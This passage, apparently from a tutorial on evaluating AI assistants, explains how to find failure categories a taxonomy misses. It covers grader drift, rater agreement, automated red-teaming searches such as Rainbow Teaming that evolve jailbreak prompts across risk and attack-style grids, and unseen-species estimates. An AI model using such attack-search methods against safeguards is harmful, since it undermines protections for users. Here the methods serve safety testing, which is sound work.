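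Standards can also shift over months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Voters can prefer either answer, call it a tie or say both are bad. The study included only fixed model versions, so any change had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

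Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base averaging 17.1%. It rose by 1.90 points a month among returning voters, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the increase. Harder prompts might explain some of it, but the rise remained after controls for language, content and difficulty. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, so people became harder to satisfy without changing their view of which model was better.

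Arena's voters have no written criteria, and graders with clear definitions may drift less. Still, the result suggests two precautions. When the airline wants to know whether a new assistant is better than the old one, graders can compare the two side by side. When it needs a failure rate, graders can also regrade a fixed set of old outputs, mixed in with the new ones so they don't recognize them.

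For example, suppose graders failed 10% of the old assistant's outputs in January. In June they fail 14% of the new assistant's outputs on the same requests, but when they regrade the January outputs, they fail 16%. The new assistant is probably slightly better, and the graders have become stricter. This correction assumes that the graders became stricter about all outputs by a similar amount. Chen and colleagues found that this was roughly true on Arena. When they estimated the monthly drift from other models' votes and subtracted it, the average rise for each model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) makes a similar correction, using control ideas to anchor two waves of human ratings.

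### Listing errors without the taxonomy

One way to look for missing categories is to have someone list errors without seeing the taxonomy, then check whether each error fits one of its categories. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) did this for models that look for security flaws in C and C++ code. Its taxonomy has eight categories of faulty reasoning, such as relying on an unsupported assumption or describing a path through the code that doesn't exist.

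Three models described any flaws they found in 3,000 analyses by six other models. They used 324 distinct labels a total of 41,365 times, and 313 of those labels fitted one of the eight categories. This is a harder test than ErrorAtlas's, which measured coverage on the same errors used to create its categories.

The other 11 labels were used only 21 times. Eleven of those uses concerned formatting mistakes, such as misnumbered steps, and the other ten were one-off labels for details of a particular function, such as the wrong type of lock. Hu and colleagues define a class of reasoning error as a recurring pattern, so they exclude these. That is reasonable for a taxonomy of common errors, but a rare failure then can't count as a gap, however serious it is. An airline that found one customer stranded abroad would want to search for similar cases before dismissing the label as noise.

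The test also favours the taxonomy in several ways:

- The analyses were not free text. Each model had to fill in a form listing variables, operations, paths and changes of state, and the eight categories correspond to parts of that form. Judges who read it will naturally report missing variables and undeclared paths. They are less likely to notice an error that the form has no field for, such as misjudging whether an attacker could ever reach the code.
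- Some categories are broad enough to absorb almost anything nearby. "External assumption" covers any unsupported claim about how other code behaves.
- Matching labels to categories takes judgment. Hu and colleagues put "omitted guard" under incomplete traces, but a missing guard could also be an error about the path. They give no figure for how often two people would make the same match.
- The judges may have reported errors that weren't there. In a later test, one of them flagged a change of state that appeared in neither the code nor the analysis.

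The judges also differed widely. DeepSeek-V3 accounted for about half of all the matched reports, more than GPT-4.1 and Mistral Large combined. (The paper's text says that Mistral reported far more errors of three types, but its table attributes those to DeepSeek.)

The result is therefore good evidence that the taxonomy covers the common errors in this form, but weak evidence that it covers errors in vulnerability analysis generally. A stricter test would use free-text analyses and have independent people match the labels, with "none of these" as an option. The testers could also secretly remove one category before the matching. If people still match its labels to the remaining seven categories, the matching is too lenient to reveal a gap.

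### Agreement on the answer and on the reason

Even if a taxonomy covers every error, other graders may not reproduce its labels. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who rated chatbot answers sometimes explained their scores differently even when the scores were unanimous. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) measured this disagreement for a category called Compositional Collapse, in which a model notices a necessary part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. Twelve models answered school mathematics problems in 11 languages. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 2,316 of the answers and looked for evidence of each failure category.

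Of the 1,546 failures, 50.1% had evidence for more than one category, nearly always Collapse and Reasoning Drift, in which the reasoning starts well but a late error ruins it. The software gave each failure a single label by testing the categories in a fixed order. Collapse was the most common label in all 12 models when it was tested first, but moving Drift to first place made Drift the most common in 11 of them.

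Across all possible orders, Collapse's share ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. The higher figure is the share of failures with any evidence of Collapse, and the lower is the share with evidence of Collapse alone. FORMALRX also uses a fixed order to give every error exactly one label, so anyone comparing the totals should check how much they depend on that order. Letting a failure have several labels avoids this dependence.

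Beesetty also asked native speakers of all 11 languages to judge 179 of the answers. For the 142 that they considered wrong, they said whether the model had noticed a detail and then dropped it. Their labels compare with the inspector's as follows:

| | Native speaker: Collapse | Native speaker: not Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector: Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Inspector: not Collapse | 14 | 34 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7%. But some agreement happens by chance. The inspector said "Collapse" 66.2% of the time and the native speakers 36.6%, so if their labels were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.662 × 0.366 + 0.338 × 0.634 = 45.7%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

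κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) ≈ 0.09.

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. On whether the answer was correct, kappa was 0.932.

Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers. On the 121 that this second group didn't mark "unclear", the two groups of humans agreed with a kappa of 0.659, while neither got above 0.094 with the inspector. People could apply Collapse consistently, so the problem was the inspector, not a vague category that needed to be merged or dropped.

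The inspector's instructions caused the low agreement. They told it to count details that the model had "noticed or invented", asked for evidence of every category, and included no example. When the inspector's model received the human instructions word for word, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 answers it could label. The two groups of people had also read the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow interpretation. Even so, the testers should try better instructions and a second human grader before they delete a category.

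Checking one model against another would not have revealed this. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed more with the inspector (0.333) than with the people (0.090 at most), though not strongly with either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that agreement among model judges isn't sufficient validation and recommends comparing the judges' results with human or task-based criteria.

### A translation error that looked like a model failure

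The inspector reported Collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of native speakers did. Beesetty split the comparison by language and set of problems, and found that much of the excess came from one set of two problems. In the English version, a man has dogs with "13 puppies with spots" each, and the question asks what percentage of all the puppies have spots. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots". The answer key gives 89%, but the translated text supports 11%, which models typically answered.

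All 12 models scored zero on these problems in Bengali and Chinese. The inspector labelled 27 of the 32 sampled answers as Collapse, meaning that the model had noticed the spots and then forgotten them. The two groups of people gave that label to only four and eight. One native speaker explained that the model had counted the puppies as unspotted because the question didn't mention spots. Outside this set of problems, the inspector used the label only 1.17 times as often as people did, but disagreement about individual answers remained high (kappa 0.180).

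An automatic comparison of the numbers in each translation had found other errors but missed this one, because every number was still there. A team that looked only at the scores might have made Bengali a failure dimension and asked its developers to improve the model's reasoning in that language.

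## Red teaming and automated search for new failures

Clustering failures, reading outputs and revising a taxonomy all start from existing conversations. If no customer in the airline's records has asked to travel with a guide dog, those methods can't show how the travel assistant would respond. Red teaming produces new inputs. Whether it can find a dimension missing from the matrix depends largely on where the people running it decide to search, what they keep and what they write down.

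### The worst known prompt for every cell

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) organized an automated search around a grid of ten risk categories, such as "Criminal Planning", and ten attack styles, such as "Role Play". Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination. They call the filled grid an archive, a term from MAP-Elites, the older search algorithm on which they based their method.

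The search repeats four steps:

1. The software picks a random prompt from the archive and a different cell as its destination. It favors destinations whose current entries have low scores.
2. A language model, the mutator, rewrites the prompt once to fit the new risk category and once to fit the new style. The software discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. The model under test answers the new prompt.
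4. Another language model, the judge, compares this answer with the answer to the destination cell's current prompt. If the new answer is more unsafe, the new prompt takes over the cell.

The score in step 1 is the probability that an answer is unsafe, as estimated by the safety classifier Llama Guard. It is used only to steer the search toward weak cells. The judge decides on replacements by comparing the two answers several times, with their order swapped, and taking a majority vote. Samvelyan and colleagues say they don't also use the score to decide on replacements because language models agree with people more often when comparing two answers than when grading one, and because a score with a fixed maximum can't separate two prompts that have both reached it.

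After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe answers from two small Llama models, and 98% drew them from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 graded these answers. In a check on 100 examples, its grades matched people's 81% of the time, while people agreed with each other 83% of the time. The search did worse when it did not use its earlier finds, or when it could rewrite a prompt only for the cell it came from, which suggests that a prompt that works in one cell is a good starting point for another.

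The 92% is closer to a coverage figure, the share of cells for which the search ended with a working attack. It doesn't mean that the model gives unsafe answers 92% of the time, because the archive contains only the winners of up to 20 attempts per cell on average. The models tested are old, but the same caution would apply to any model.

### Why the grid can't grow a dimension

The archive is a coverage matrix that holds the worst known input for each cell instead of a typical one. Samvelyan and colleagues accurately describe the resulting prompts as covering every combination of features that the archive specifies. The archive stays at 100 cells throughout the search because none of the four steps can add a row, a column or a new axis.

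Suppose the airline's testers run the same kind of search on a grid of five request types and four languages. The mutator writes a Swahili refund claim in which the customer changes their mind. The assistant fails badly, so this conversation takes over its cell. The mutator then uses it as a starting point for other cells, copying the change of mind into English bookings and Hindi cancellations. Eventually, all 20 cells might contain a customer who changes their mind. The testers would see 20 failures spread evenly over request types and languages, and might look for 20 separate problems.

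In this case the search has found the missing dimension but hasn't recorded it. Somebody has to read the 20 conversations together to notice what they share. The similarity check in step 2 doesn't prevent this, because it compares each new prompt only with the prompt it came from, not with the rest of the archive.

The archive also deletes the loser of every comparison. If an earlier Hindi cancellation had exposed a different fault, such as a misread date format, the change-of-mind conversation may have overwritten it. The testers should therefore save every failed conversation, including those the archive deletes.

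The cell labels need checking too. The software chooses a prompt's cell before the mutator writes the prompt, so it doesn't need a classifier to assign one. Samvelyan and colleagues count this as an advantage, since classifiers make mistakes. But a mutator can also write a prompt that doesn't fit its assigned cell. When the researchers measured success with Llama Guard, an answer counted only if it violated the assigned risk category. GPT-4 judged only whether an answer was unsafe in general, so neither measure would detect a prompt in the wrong style.

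Once someone has thought of a new dimension, adding it is easy. The software accepts any list of features, including numerical ones such as prompt length, so "changes request midway" could become a third axis for the next search.

### Preset cells or free groups

Later methods have changed what fills the grid or dropped it. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) keeps the grid, but trains several attacker models rather than collecting prompts directly. It rewards the models for producing attacks with particular combinations of risk and style, using the 14 risk categories of Llama Guard 3 and an extended version of Rainbow Teaming's list of styles. "Quality-diversity" describes any search for a set of solutions that are each good and differ from one another.

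One argument for preset categories is that the usual measures of diversity are too shallow. Many earlier methods count prompts as diverse if they share few words or if their embeddings are far apart. Two prompts can meet both conditions and still be attempts to elicit the same harm in the same way. Prompts from different cells should differ in ways that matter to a safety team.

Wang and colleagues report a 27.63% improvement in coverage of these combinations over earlier ways of training attackers. The earlier methods didn't reward attackers for matching the categories, so their lower coverage isn't surprising. The result is useful for a team that trusts its categories, but an attacker earns no reward for finding a harm outside the 14 categories, and that harm doesn't count toward coverage. Wang and colleagues say their framework can work with any definition of behavior, but the testers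 still have to provide one.

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, studied a search that has no grid. Their program ToxSearch-S creates new prompts by altering and combining successful ones. It groups similar prompts into "species" and uses the species to decide which prompts to build on next. A species can form around a property that nobody listed in advance, which can't happen in Rainbow Teaming.

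The program still needs a definition of "similar", and Shelar and Desell compared two. The first uses the distance between the prompts' embeddings, and the second uses a language model's judgment of whether the prompts imply each other. They combined each definition with two grouping rules. Under the leader rule, a prompt joins a group if it is similar enough to the group's best member. Under the chain rule, it can join by being similar to some members, even if it is unlike most of the group. The table shows how the four combinations grouped 3,139 prompts from earlier runs.

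| Similarity | Rule | Groups | Largest group's share of grouped prompts | Off-topic members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 356 | 6% | 0.14% |
| Embeddings | Chain | 167 | 14% | 1.7% |
| Mutual implication | Leader | 463 | 2% | 6.6% |
| Mutual implication | Chain | 10 | 96% | 80.6% |

The same prompts therefore form 463 groups or 10, depending on choices unrelated to the model under test. Chains can help when a slice is varied, as with refund claims that range from cancelled flights to illness. With mutual implication, however, they linked prompts on unrelated topics through intermediate prompts.

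Shelar and Desell then ran each combination ten times from the same 50 starting prompts, with 2,000 prompts per run. They scored each run by a moderation tool's ratings of the answers to its 50 most successful prompts. The median score was 0.80 for both versions with the chain rule, 0.69 and 0.63 for the versions with the leader rule, and 0.60 for a search without groups. The runs varied so much that the chain rule's advantage over the leader rule could be due to chance. In all these searches, the top 50 prompts became less diverse as the scores rose.

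The number of groups was a poor measure of both success and variety. The version with mutual implication and chains typically ended with two groups, one containing nearly all the grouped prompts, yet it tied for the highest score. In the top band of scores, the version with embeddings and chains had 21 groups on 20 topics. The mutual-implication version had 70 ungrouped prompts in that band, but they covered only seven topics, and 34 of them were associated with a single starting prompt.

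These topics are mostly those of the 50 starting prompts, so the experiment mainly measures how well a search preserves its initial variety and is weaker evidence about whether the search finds anything new. The score also comes from one category of one moderation tool. If an airline scored conversations only for rudeness, its search could run without a grid for weeks and never keep a conversation on the grounds that the assistant had booked the wrong day.

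Free groups can be new, unlike a grid's cells, which have clear names but are fixed in advance. However, someone still has to read each free group and decide what it represents, as with any cluster of failures.

### A model that invents the tasks

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, argue that methods such as Rainbow Teaming make existing safety checks more comprehensive but can't create new tasks that might reveal completely unknown capabilities. In their method, one language model, the scientist, proposes tasks and another, the subject, attempts them. The same model can play both parts. Each round, or generation, works as follows:

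1. The scientist sees a random sample of tasks from an archive. At first, the archive contains only trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting.
2. The scientist writes a new task family as a short program, which includes several versions of the task, instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. It also checks how easily the subject solves the task and adjusts the difficulty.
3. The software uses embeddings to find the most similar tasks in the archive. The scientist then decides whether its proposal is "interestingly new" compared with them, and discards the proposal if it isn't.
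4. The subject attempts the task several times. The software logs consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a failure mode.

This archive has no fixed number of places, so it can grow in directions that its designers didn't plan. In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both scientist and subject for 5,000 generations. It judged 1,330 of its tasks to be new, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into 25 clusters, including puzzles, code generation and legal interpretation. Tasks cost about ten cents each to create. One task was to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalize each word and replace "dog" with "cat". GPT-4o made the first two changes but didn't replace "dog".

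The 25 clusters group tasks by what the subject has to do and include tasks that GPT-4o solved, so they are not 25 kinds of failure. They could suggest values for a dimension such as request type, but someone would still have to read the wrong answers to identify the failure categories.

To check the results, Lu and colleagues had people read a task's description, its instructions and GPT-4o's answer, then judge whether the task was valid, how difficult it was and whether the answer was correct. The participants considered 92.2% of the tasks valid. The automatic grading matched their judgments with an F1 score of 0.86, although agreement was lower on very difficult tasks. The automatic grader was also slightly too lenient, which is worse than being too strict when looking for failures, because a wrong answer can be recorded as a capability.

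The survey did not ask whether the tasks were new. Only the scientist judged that, so the 1,330 "new" tasks are those that GPT-4o considered different from the nearest ones in its own archive. Two further experiments suggest that the count depends more on the scientist than on the model under test. When GPT-4o proposed tasks for a much weaker model, Llama 3 8B, it found 1,395 new ones, 5% more, in similar broad categories. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed tasks for GPT-4o, the count more than doubled to 2,873, and the tasks formed 46 clusters.

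Some of the extra tasks do seem to test something new. Lu and colleagues describe Claude's tasks as more creative and interdisciplinary, with subjects such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echoes. But Claude also judged the novelty of its own proposals, and the counts alone don't show whether it was more inventive or less strict. The airline could check this by asking a colleague whether pairs of accepted tasks that are close together in the archive test different things.

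The same problem affects two other results. At the end of the 5,000 generations, GPT-4o still judged about 20% of its proposals interestingly new, compared with an average of 27% for the whole run. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the search hadn't fully uncovered GPT-4o's capabilities. They may be right, but a filter that accepts minor variations could produce the same steady rate. Estimating what remains undiscovered requires a more reliable way to tell categories apart.

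They also found that repeated runs produced similar collections of tasks, which they interpret as a stable "signature" of the model, but a scientist with consistent blind spots would also produce similar collections. They recommend using several different scientists, which the results with Claude support. They also recommend using the method alongside existing tests.

The tasks were also limited in format. All of them were single-turn text, so neither scientist could have proposed a customer who changes their mind after seeing a flight. A search that allows any topic can still hold another dimension constant. Before using such a method, the airline should let the scientist write the customer's later messages, change the results of the assistant's tools and choose how long the conversation lasts.

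### Giving people parameters

Human red teamers face a similar choice between preset and open searches, and the instructions usually make it for them. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, generated a separate instruction for each attempt by filling in a template with up to five parameters:

- the rule that the red teamer should try to make the model break
- how adversarial to be (low, medium or high)
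- a use case, such as searching for information
- a topic, which the red teamer chooses before starting
- for rules about hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group that the model should target

This is a tuple from a coverage matrix, except that the topic is freely chosen and a person carries the tuple out in a live conversation instead of a language model turning it into a single request. The study collected 8,360 conversations from 225 red teamers, averaging 16 turns each. Two people then rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating.

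The parameters make it possible to analyze combinations afterwards. Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference between races or between genders in how often the model produced hate speech or stereotypes. But its behavior depended on combinations of race and gender, and it was more likely to produce them about some groups of non-white women. A red teaming exercise that didn't control the targeted group might well have too few conversations about each combination to detect this.

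STAR could also capture unexpected failures, because after each conversation the red teamer reported whether the model had broken the assigned rule or any other rule. Adding this question to any directed search takes little effort. For example, a tester trying to get an improper refund from an airline's assistant may notice that it has revealed another passenger's address, and the form should have a place to record that.

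Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with data from two red teaming efforts that gave less specific instructions. One was an earlier study by Anthropic, and the other took place at DEFCON, a hacker conference. They also included conversations that real users of a proprietary system had flagged for undesired behavior. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source, embedded them and divided them into 20 clusters. The table uses their counts. Its last column covers three clusters made up mostly of conversations from real users: advice and recommendations; image analysis and software; and cases where the model was unable to respond.

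| Source | Share in the source's own three largest clusters | Share in the three clusters dominated by real users |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | 56% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 52% | 0.6% |
| DEFCON | 43% | 0.7% |
| Flagged by real users | 55% | 49% |

STAR's largest clusters were about gender stereotypes, racism and medical topics, which its instructions had named. The other two efforts concentrated on different subjects, such as malicious requests in Anthropic's and passwords and personal data in DEFCON's. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions do not provide broader coverage than structured ones, and that STAR gives more control without more clustering.

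The evidence for control is convincing, but the evidence on breadth is less clear. The paper describes STAR's clustering as "low" in the text and "similar" to the other efforts in a caption. By the counts in the table, STAR was slightly more concentrated than Anthropic's data and clearly more concentrated than DEFCON's. The comparison also used existing datasets, so the efforts differed in participants, models and aims as well as instructions. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a controlled experiment.

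The last column is more worrying than the small differences in the first. Almost half of the conversations users flagged were in clusters that contained about 1% of each red teaming dataset. Some of this gap has innocent explanations, such as the STAR red teamers being unable to upload documents, and the embeddings may partly reflect differences in writing style. Still, neither the structured exercise nor the open ones came close to covering the problems users reported. The airline can make the same comparison by clustering its red teaming conversations with customer complaints and looking for clusters that contain only complaints.

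Weidinger and colleagues used only five parameters because people can keep only so many conditions in mind during a conversation. They also warn that specialists may find it harder to use their expertise under rigid instructions, so they suggest giving them the parameters as starting points. An experienced customer service agent who has to play a first-time customer claiming a refund in clean Spanish may never try the trick that a real customer used last week.

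### What practitioners count as diverse

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who had built their own red teaming datasets and 10 who had reused existing ones. Those who reused a dataset usually adopted its definitions of harm. They tended to judge diversity by the dataset's categories or by another published taxonomy. One participant considered a dataset representative because it contained examples from every category of the taxonomy that had guided the work. Participants rarely asked whether these taxonomies were complete.

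Coverage matrices have the same blind spot. A category can also look better covered than it is. One participant said that a dataset with more than 100 labelled harmful actions mostly repeated the same ones in different words.

Of two participants who worked from real interactions between people and models, one defined 22 categories before the red teaming began, while the other collected the interactions first and clustered them into six types of risk. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues point out that preset categories keep the work aligned with its goals but can miss unexpected harms. Categories that emerge from the data can capture such harms, they add, but depend more on the researcher's judgment.

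Other choices narrowed the search before anyone wrote a prompt. Nineteen of the 22 participants worked on single-turn prompts. All 22 had a background in computer science, and none had worked with an expert from another field specifically on red teaming. One team that built a dataset about social stigmas asked people for suggestions and reviewed papers, but kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

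The sample limits how far these findings apply, since most of the 22 participants were researchers or students and only three came from industry. The interviews also relied on what people said about their work and didn't measure how many harms they missed. But the same problem could easily arise at the airline. If its testers report that their red teaming covered all five request types and four languages, a manager could reasonably conclude that it was diverse. A better report would also state which failures fell outside the planned categories and who had looked for them.

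### Instructions and success rates

Red-teaming instructions vary widely in how specific they are. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the instructions used in 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories. They also differed in length, in whether they included examples or defined harm, in the time available (thirty minutes to two weeks) and in eight other ways.

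They then tested some of these differences. They had a language model rewrite the instructions from five real exercises for each of three types of risk, at three levels of specificity. Low-specificity instructions named only the general type of harm, medium ones named a subtype, and high ones added a single specific harm within that subtype. This produced 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 instruction sets. For each set, an attacker model wrote 100 prompts, which an existing automated method then refined against five target models. Of the resulting 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

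| Type of harm | Low specificity | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, the least specific instructions had the highest success rate and the moderately specific ones the lowest. The average rose again for the most specific instructions only because of psychological harm. For the other two types of harm, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. An organization that used the average to choose how specific to make its instructions would choose the wrong level for psychological harm.

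Even the pattern for each type may depend on the particular harms chosen, because the experiment used only one harm per type at high specificity. If the models were especially vulnerable to the one chosen for psychological harm, success would rise at that level even if specificity had no effect. The experiment would need several harms at each level to separate the effect of specificity from the effect of the particular harm.

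The differences are also less certain than they might seem from 20,812 results. Every comparison between the levels is reported as statistically significant, and the statistical model allows for variation between templates, types of harm and target models, but it has no term for the individual instruction set. Attempts from the same set are probably similar, so the significance tests may overstate the evidence. However, Feffer and colleagues report the same main patterns when a frontier model wrote the attacks and when it was the target.

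Success rates differed more with other features of the instructions. Attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Success rates were also higher with short or long instructions than with medium-length ones. These results are weaker evidence because Feffer and colleagues didn't vary the features on purpose. Whether an instruction had examples or definitions depended on which of the five original exercises it came from, so something else about those exercises may explain the differences.

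Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is largely "a design decision, not a discovery", since an exercise can't show that harms are absent if its instructions didn't tell participants to look for them. This warning is sensible and matches the interviews. But the experiment measured how often attacks succeeded. It didn't count the distinct kinds of failure each instruction revealed, or how many were new, so it doesn't settle which instructions help people discover more.

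The two measures can easily rank groups of testers in opposite orders. Suppose the airline tells one group to make the assistant promise a refund that the airline doesn't give. They succeed in 30 of 100 conversations, and all 30 failures are in one known category. The airline tells another group to make the assistant fail in any way they can. They succeed in only 15 of 100, but those failures fall into six categories, including one that isn't in the taxonomy.

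CheckList's small user study counted bugs rather than successful attempts, and people given a list of capabilities found more bugs than people without one. Some direction can therefore help testers, particularly if they would otherwise repeat their first idea. But the study counted bugs in listed capabilities the same as bugs nobody had foreseen, so it doesn't settle whether a list helps testers find unforeseen failures.

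The airline could run its own comparison in its next round of red teaming by randomly assigning testers to the specific or the open instruction and giving everyone the same amount of time. A colleague who doesn't know which group a failure came from would sort the failures into categories and count those missing from the current taxonomy. For the results to be useful later, the testers need to keep the exact instructions, any examples they contained, the time allowed, every attempt, successful or not, and the rule for calling an answer a failure. If a language model ran the search, they should also save the starting prompts, the similarity measure, and the names of the models that proposed the inputs and judged their novelty.

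## Estimating how much remains undiscovered

After reading, clustering and red teaming, the airline's testers have a list of failure categories and want to know how much is missing from it. Ecologists have the same problem when they trap insects in a rainforest and try to estimate how many species they haven't caught. Statisticians call this the unseen-species problem.

Suppose the testers draw 200 failures at random from real conversations and sort each into one of 14 categories that they create as they go. Five categories appear once, three appear twice, and the other six account for the remaining 189 failures.

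### The chance that the next failure is new

The missing mass is the probability that the next sampled failure belongs to a category not yet seen. We can estimate it by treating each of the 200 failures as if it were the last one sampled and counting how many would have introduced a new category. A failure would have done so only if none of the other 199 share its category. This is true of five failures, so the estimated missing mass is 5/200, or 2.5%.

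In general, the estimate is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of categories seen exactly once and n is the number of failures. Statisticians call it the Good-Turing estimate because I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, who had developed it while breaking codes in the Second World War.

The pretence introduces a small error because it compares each failure with 199 others instead of 200. If pᵢ is the share of all failures that belong to category i, the average values are

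average of f₁/n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

average missing mass = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, but never by more than 1/n, which is half a percentage point here.

Chance variation matters more. A standard large-sample approximation puts the standard error at √(f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂)/n, where f₂ is the number of categories seen twice. That is 1.6 percentage points here, so the missing mass could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 5.7%. A guarantee that holds for every possible set of categories is much weaker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates one by McAllester and Ortiz, in which the estimate is within

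1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/n)

of the true missing mass with probability at least 1 − γ. For 200 failures and 95% confidence, this comes to 36 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 10,000 failures.

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) proposes a correction for small samples that moves the estimate toward 50%, with a larger shift when more of the evidence comes from categories seen once. With the paper's settings, it would raise the 2.5% estimate to 2.7% at most. In 144 experiments on artificial data, the corrected estimate of the missing mass did about as well as plain Good-Turing, and both beat several more elaborate methods. On text from Shakespeare, the correction did better than Good-Turing. These results are mildly encouraging, but a formula can't make up for having only five rare categories.

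### How many categories are left

The testers may also want to know how many categories they haven't seen. The Chao1 estimate of the total is

S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂),

where S is the number of categories seen so far. Here it is 14 + 0.995 × 25/6, or about 18.

The formula comes from assuming that all the rare categories, seen and unseen, are equally common. If each appears λ times on average in a sample of this size, the numbers of categories seen zero, one and two times are in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. The number unseen is then f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of categories seen once and twice. With five categories seen once and three seen twice, λ is 1.2, and about four categories are unseen.

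Real categories rarely occur at such even rates. Suppose there are 40 more kinds of failure, each accounting for one failure in 10,000. On average, fewer than one of the 40 would appear among 200 failures, so the sample would look much the same. The true total would be about 58 categories instead of 18, but the missing mass would rise by only 0.4 percentage points. Statisticians therefore treat Chao1 as an estimate of a lower bound on the total number of categories.

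An estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of unseen answers, can be accurate even when an estimate of their number is far too low. In a worked example from Vipulanandan and colleagues, a language model answered "Which oil producer is a close ally of the United States?" 15 times, and the answers fell into six groups, three seen once and two seen twice. They assumed that 21 further answers were possible, each with a 1% chance. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass was 3/15, or 20%, close to the assumed 21%. The Chao1 estimate of the number of unseen answers was 2.25, compared with the assumed 21.

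The Chao1 estimate can also be too high in a particular sample. The airline's estimate of 18 categories would rise to 23 if one of the three categories seen twice had appeared only once, and fall to 16 if one of the five seen once had appeared twice. The testers should probably report "at least a few more categories" instead of an exact number.

The missing mass is more useful for deciding whether the list covers most failures, and the number of unseen categories for judging how many different problems the developers may still have to fix. Neither measures harm, because an unseen category could be a trivial spelling error or an error that leaves a customer stranded abroad.

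### Software testing as species discovery

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods from ecology to software testing, applying them to fuzzers, which are tools that test a program by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each input is like a trapped insect, and its "species" is an aspect of the program's behavior on that input, such as the path it took through the code.

His main example is a week-long test of an image library. These are the figures from its first day:

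| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of reachable paths found (from Chao1) | 78% | 98% |

The fuzzer had not crashed the library, but Böhme shows that the missing mass still gives an upper bound on the chance of a crash. An input that crashes the program counts as a different species from one that takes the same path safely. Since no crash has occurred, every crashing species is undiscovered, and their combined probability can't exceed that of all undiscovered species, which is about 0.8 in a million.

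This residual-risk bound has several conditions:

- It covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate.
- The checking software has to recognize an error when one occurs.
- The probability of each species must stay roughly constant during the test.
- The same input must always produce the same behavior, unless the testers count the source of randomness as part of the input.

A language model can meet the last condition if its randomness works the same way in every test. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) distinguishes this case from that of a program whose behavior changes because of earlier tests. If the travel assistant remembers previous customers, the testers need to reset its memory before each conversation.

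Under these conditions, a simpler bound is also available. If n independent inputs produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. The species-based figure here is 95/n, about 30 times larger. Böhme argues that information about species makes the risk estimate more accurate, but counting the passes gives a tighter bound on the chance that the next input fails. The Good-Turing estimate is more useful for measuring how much of the program's behavior the test hasn't exercised.

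To test the estimates, he ran a fuzzer on six programs, ten times each for 100 hours. The estimated total number of paths was within 10% of the reference value after 12 hours for four programs and after 48 hours for the other two. But the reference was each run's own value at 100 hours, so the error was bound to shrink as the run approached that point. For one of the two programs that took 48 hours, the average number of known paths rose from 7,656 at 100 hours to 10,846 by 800 hours. Early estimates could also be far too high. After one minute, the average estimate for one program was about seven times the reference value.

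### The chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect

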